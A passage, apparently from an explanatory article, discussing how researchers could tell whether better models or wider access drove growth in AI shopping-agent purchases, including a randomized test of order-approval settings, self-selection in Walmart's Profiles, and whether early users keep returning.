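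To tell whether better models or wider access was responsible, researchers would need order logs that record the model version and approval setting for every attempt, which companies seldom publish. If the same users completed more purchases at the same shops after a model update, the update would explain the increase. Wider access would be the better explanation if completion rates stayed flat while the number of users rose.

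To measure the effect of approval, a company could randomly assign new users to two groups with the same model and the same shops. One group would approve every order and the other would set a $50 limit. The company would compare how often people used the agent, how many orders they completed and how many they returned. Walmart's Profiles will create two such groups, but customers choose their own setting, and the careful ones will probably choose approval. Comparing those groups would therefore mix the effect of the setting with the effect of customers' habits.

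Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, told The New York Times that users "seem to be coming back", and described the technology as three months old. Many of the people who tried an agent in November may have done so out of curiosity and may soon stop, as most of ChatGPT agent's early users did within a few months. The number who use one again in an ordinary week in spring, without a sale to prompt them, would be a better measure of whether agents have become useful.
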